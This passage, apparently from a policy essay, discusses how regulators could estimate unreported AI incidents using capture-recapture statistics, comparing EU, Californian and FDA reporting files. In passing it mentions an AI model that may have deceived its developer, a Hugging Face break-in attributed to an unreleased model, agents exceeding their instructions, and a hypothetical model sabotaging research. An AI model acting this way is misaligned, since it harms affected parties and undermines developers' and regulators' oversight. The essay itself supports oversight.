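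The AI Office therefore received reports on either one or two of these three incidents. This proportion isn't a capture fraction, because all three incidents became public and two of them may not meet the legal definition of a serious incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the wiki incident doesn't clearly meet that definition, since nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed.

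The definitions also differ between jurisdictions. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable in the EU. Arnold and Llerena think US state laws arguably didn't cover it. The model may have deceived OpenAI, but it is hard to show that an incident with limited damage demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An analyst comparing the European and Californian files could mistake an incident that California's law doesn't cover for one the developer failed to report.

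### Medical devices as a file open to the public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps similar reports on medical devices in MAUDE, a database that anyone can read. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, generally within 30 days. MAUDE is broader than the AI files because the malfunctions include near misses.

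Hospitals also have to report, but their reports don't provide an independent second list, because manufacturers often learn of injuries from these reports. Hospitals report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, which then has to report them to the FDA.

The reporting form has no field for whether a device uses AI. Researchers can look up the product on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, but a report about a listed product may describe a problem unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable. A doctor who receives a wrong result may also not know that an algorithm produced it. The reports don't show how often a device was used, and the FDA warns against using them to calculate how often problems occur.

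A few manufacturers' reporting habits can determine the total. If one product accounts for 900 of 1,000 reports, and its manufacturer switches from filing one report per complaint to one per ten complaints, the total falls to 190 even though the devices haven't changed.

The best-known estimate of underreporting for devices in general dates from 1986, when the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared problems in hospitals with those reported to the FDA. It concluded that less than 1% had been reported, and that serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Congress made reporting mandatory for hospitals in 1990, partly in response, so the figure can't be applied to today's reports. It also covers ordinary equipment, whose failures are easier to notice than a slightly worse prediction from an algorithm.

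A mixture model could estimate how many MAUDE reports on AI-enabled devices involve an algorithm's error but don't clearly describe it. The labelled records would be the reports that clearly describe such an error, and the unlabelled records would be all other reports on these devices. As with self-harm codes, the labelled records would probably be the obvious cases. Counting errors that nobody reported would instead require comparing a random sample of the devices' results with the patients' actual conditions.

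### Lists of five and four

Even this isn't possible with the AI files, because they contain only reported incidents and a mixture model also needs ordinary records. The obvious alternative is to compare two regulators' files, but the numbers would be tiny. The following invented example shows why such small numbers matter.

Suppose one regulator has five reports and another has four. Chapman's version of the two-list formula estimates the total number of incidents as (5 + 1)(4 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, where m is the number of incidents on both lists. The last three columns show how often each overlap would occur if the lists were independent.

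| Incidents on both lists | Estimated total | Chance if true total is 9 | Chance if true total is 14 | Chance if true total is 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1% | 13% | 45% |
| 1 | 14 | 16% | 42% | 43% |
| 2 | 9 | 48% | 36% | 12% |

One match gives an estimate of 14 incidents, but one match would be just as likely if there had been 29. Even if there had been 390, the lists would share at least one incident about 5% of the time. The regulators would know that at least eight incidents had happened, but little about how many more there were.

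A dispute over a single match would also change the estimate from 14 to 29 if the match were removed, or to 9 if one were added. Such disputes are likely because developers counted the 2026 break-ins so differently. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Two summaries of the same break-in could easily look like different incidents, and summaries of different break-ins could easily look like the same one.

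If the second list is empty, the formula gives a total of five, which would mean nothing is missing. California's list could well be empty because its definition is so narrow, and an analyst might then wrongly conclude that the European list was complete.

A useful estimate would need far more reports. If 400 incidents happened and each list independently included a fifth of them, each would have 80 reports, with about 16 in common. The estimate would have a standard error of about 20% and a 95% interval of roughly 240 to 560.

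Longer lists would help only if they were independent. The same company files both reports, as with self-driving cars that fall under both state and federal rules, and the same lawyers have probably looked at the incident first. California, New York and Illinois share a definition, which makes their files easier to compare but also makes it likely that a developer will send the same report to all three states or to none of them.

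Some EU rules create the opposite problem. Many providers of high-risk systems already report incidents under equivalent sector rules. In certain cases, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* requires these providers to use the AI Act's channel only for breaches of fundamental rights, which spares them from reporting the same incident twice. But two lists that avoid duplicates will overlap very little, so the formula would produce a very high estimate of missing incidents.

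### How companies decide what to report

A company's lawyers have to judge whether an incident meets the reporting threshold. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the reporting rules, which is a reason to report doubtful cases. It also mentions that authorities may publicise their enforcement and that affected users may sue, so companies also have reasons to argue that an incident falls below the threshold.

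To reduce the second kind of worry, the code of practice states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks this helped OpenAI to report the wiki incident even though it may not have had to. He also suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after the company had promised to disclose more. Euractiv, by contrast, suspects from the missing reports that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly. Hennis's explanation applies only if the wiki report exists, but a company could plausibly behave either way. If OpenAI and a competitor take different approaches, their counts will differ mostly because of legal advice.

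The duty to report may also depend on whether a model has been released. TNW points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, but OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Developers test their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, so the duties could exclude some of the incidents that regulators would most like to know about.

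The threshold also determines what counts as a missing event. Suppose a developer has two incidents with serious harm, 20 near misses and 200 minor cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, and reports only the two serious incidents. The capture fraction is 100% for serious incidents, 9% if near misses count, and 0.9% if everything counts. BSA, a trade association for software companies, wants a high threshold because it fears that reports of every minor glitch would bury the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena want a lower threshold for simple reports and a high one for more demanding disclosures. They argue that the purpose of a report is to find out whether an incident shows a new risk, so the developer shouldn't have to establish this before reporting.

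The code of practice already partly implements their idea. Hennis found that it mentions near misses in three places, for example as grounds for reassessing a developer's safety framework. Developers who follow the code need to know about near misses, but they don't have to report each one to the AI Office. Their internal records of near misses would probably be more informative than the reports the office receives.

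Each new duty or penalty also breaks the assumption that reporting is stable, and several come within two years. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI announced new internal rules for reporting misbehaviour by its models in mid-September. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

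The gaps between the legal dates are five, 11 and eight months. The HPV study in Girona couldn't determine the reporting propensity even with 260 weeks of data, so it can't be determined from gaps this short, with perhaps one or two reports a month. Splitting the counts at the known dates, as the Toronto study did, wouldn't help if companies change their reporting habits gradually as they see whom the Commission fines.

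### What a usable second list would need

Several proposals would collect reports from people other than developers. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid system. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could volunteer others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report through a separate channel. A central authority would set minimum data requirements, which agencies could adapt to their fields. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents. CSET's review of health care found that voluntary reporting alone had missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared.

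In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) study nine industries and recommend collecting reports from everyone likely to know about an incident. In their aviation example, an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which receives reports through one main system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff were the only source for 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%.

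These figures can test the two-list formula. In this illustrative calculation, of every 100 recorded collisions, air traffic staff reported 14, everyone else reported 93, and seven were on both lists. The formula gives 14 × 93 / 7, or 186 collisions in total, which implies that the FAA has records of only 54%. The published estimate of 91% implies a total of about 110. If that estimate is right and covers the same collisions, the odds ratio between the two lists is about 0.1, whereas it would be 1 if the lists were independent. One possible reason is that staff don't report a collision when they know that the pilot already has. A second channel for AI incidents could have the same problem if people assume the developer will report.

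Employees are a promising source of reports because they see incidents before outsiders do. In the 2026 published version of their paper, Wei and Heim call aviation's confidential reporting system the gold standard for voluntary reports. NASA runs the system instead of the FAA, and because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, it can offer anonymity and some protection from liability. Wei and Heim argue that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information.

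Anonymous reports are hard to use for capture-recapture because once someone has removed the company's name and the date from a report, nobody can match it to the company's own. The organisation that receives the reports would have to match them before removing those details, then publish only the number of matches. Employees also learn about many incidents from the same logs and monitors as their employer, so both the employees' reports and the company's would miss incidents that those systems didn't detect.

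Reports from outsiders are the best candidate for a second list. Victims, users and independent researchers don't depend on the developer's monitoring, and they were the first to make all three OpenAI incidents public. SB 53 requires California to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. That channel could supply the second list if the state asked for enough detail to match the public's reports with developers' reports and applied the same definition to both.

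The two lists would have to stay separate, which the EU's code of practice makes difficult. Under the code, developers should watch the media and incident databases for serious incidents and let users and third parties report to them. This is sensible for safety, but it means developers will often report an incident because outsiders reported it first. Researchers would need to know how the developer first learned of each incident, so that they could include on its list only the incidents it found by itself. If outsiders report 40 incidents and the developer had independently found ten of them, its detection rate for incidents of this kind would be about 25%, even if it eventually reported all 40.

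That rate would apply only to incidents that outsiders can notice, which excludes cases such as a model sabotaging its developer's research. Among incidents that do affect outsiders, the conspicuous ones are easier for both outsiders and the developer to detect, so the true rate would probably be below 25%.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to match reports between regulators. The AI Act allows the Commission to share information with other countries under a confidentiality agreement, but Arnold and Llerena warn that some US state laws restrict what a state can share. They also suggest letting companies submit anonymised and aggregated reports to reduce the burden. Aggregated reports could provide useful counts, and a measure of exposure if they included the amount of use, but nobody could match a total to individual incidents on another list.

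Regulators could avoid the problem of independence by auditing developers' internal records. The AI Office can already request information from developers, and it could ask a company for a list of everything it had tracked as an incident or near miss. Suppose the list has 300 entries that the company didn't report. The Office picks 60 of them at random and finds that six met the legal definition. It would estimate that 30 reportable incidents were missing from its file, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 60. The estimate wouldn't depend on how the company's lawyers had classified the incidents, but it would leave out any that the company hadn't noticed or recorded.
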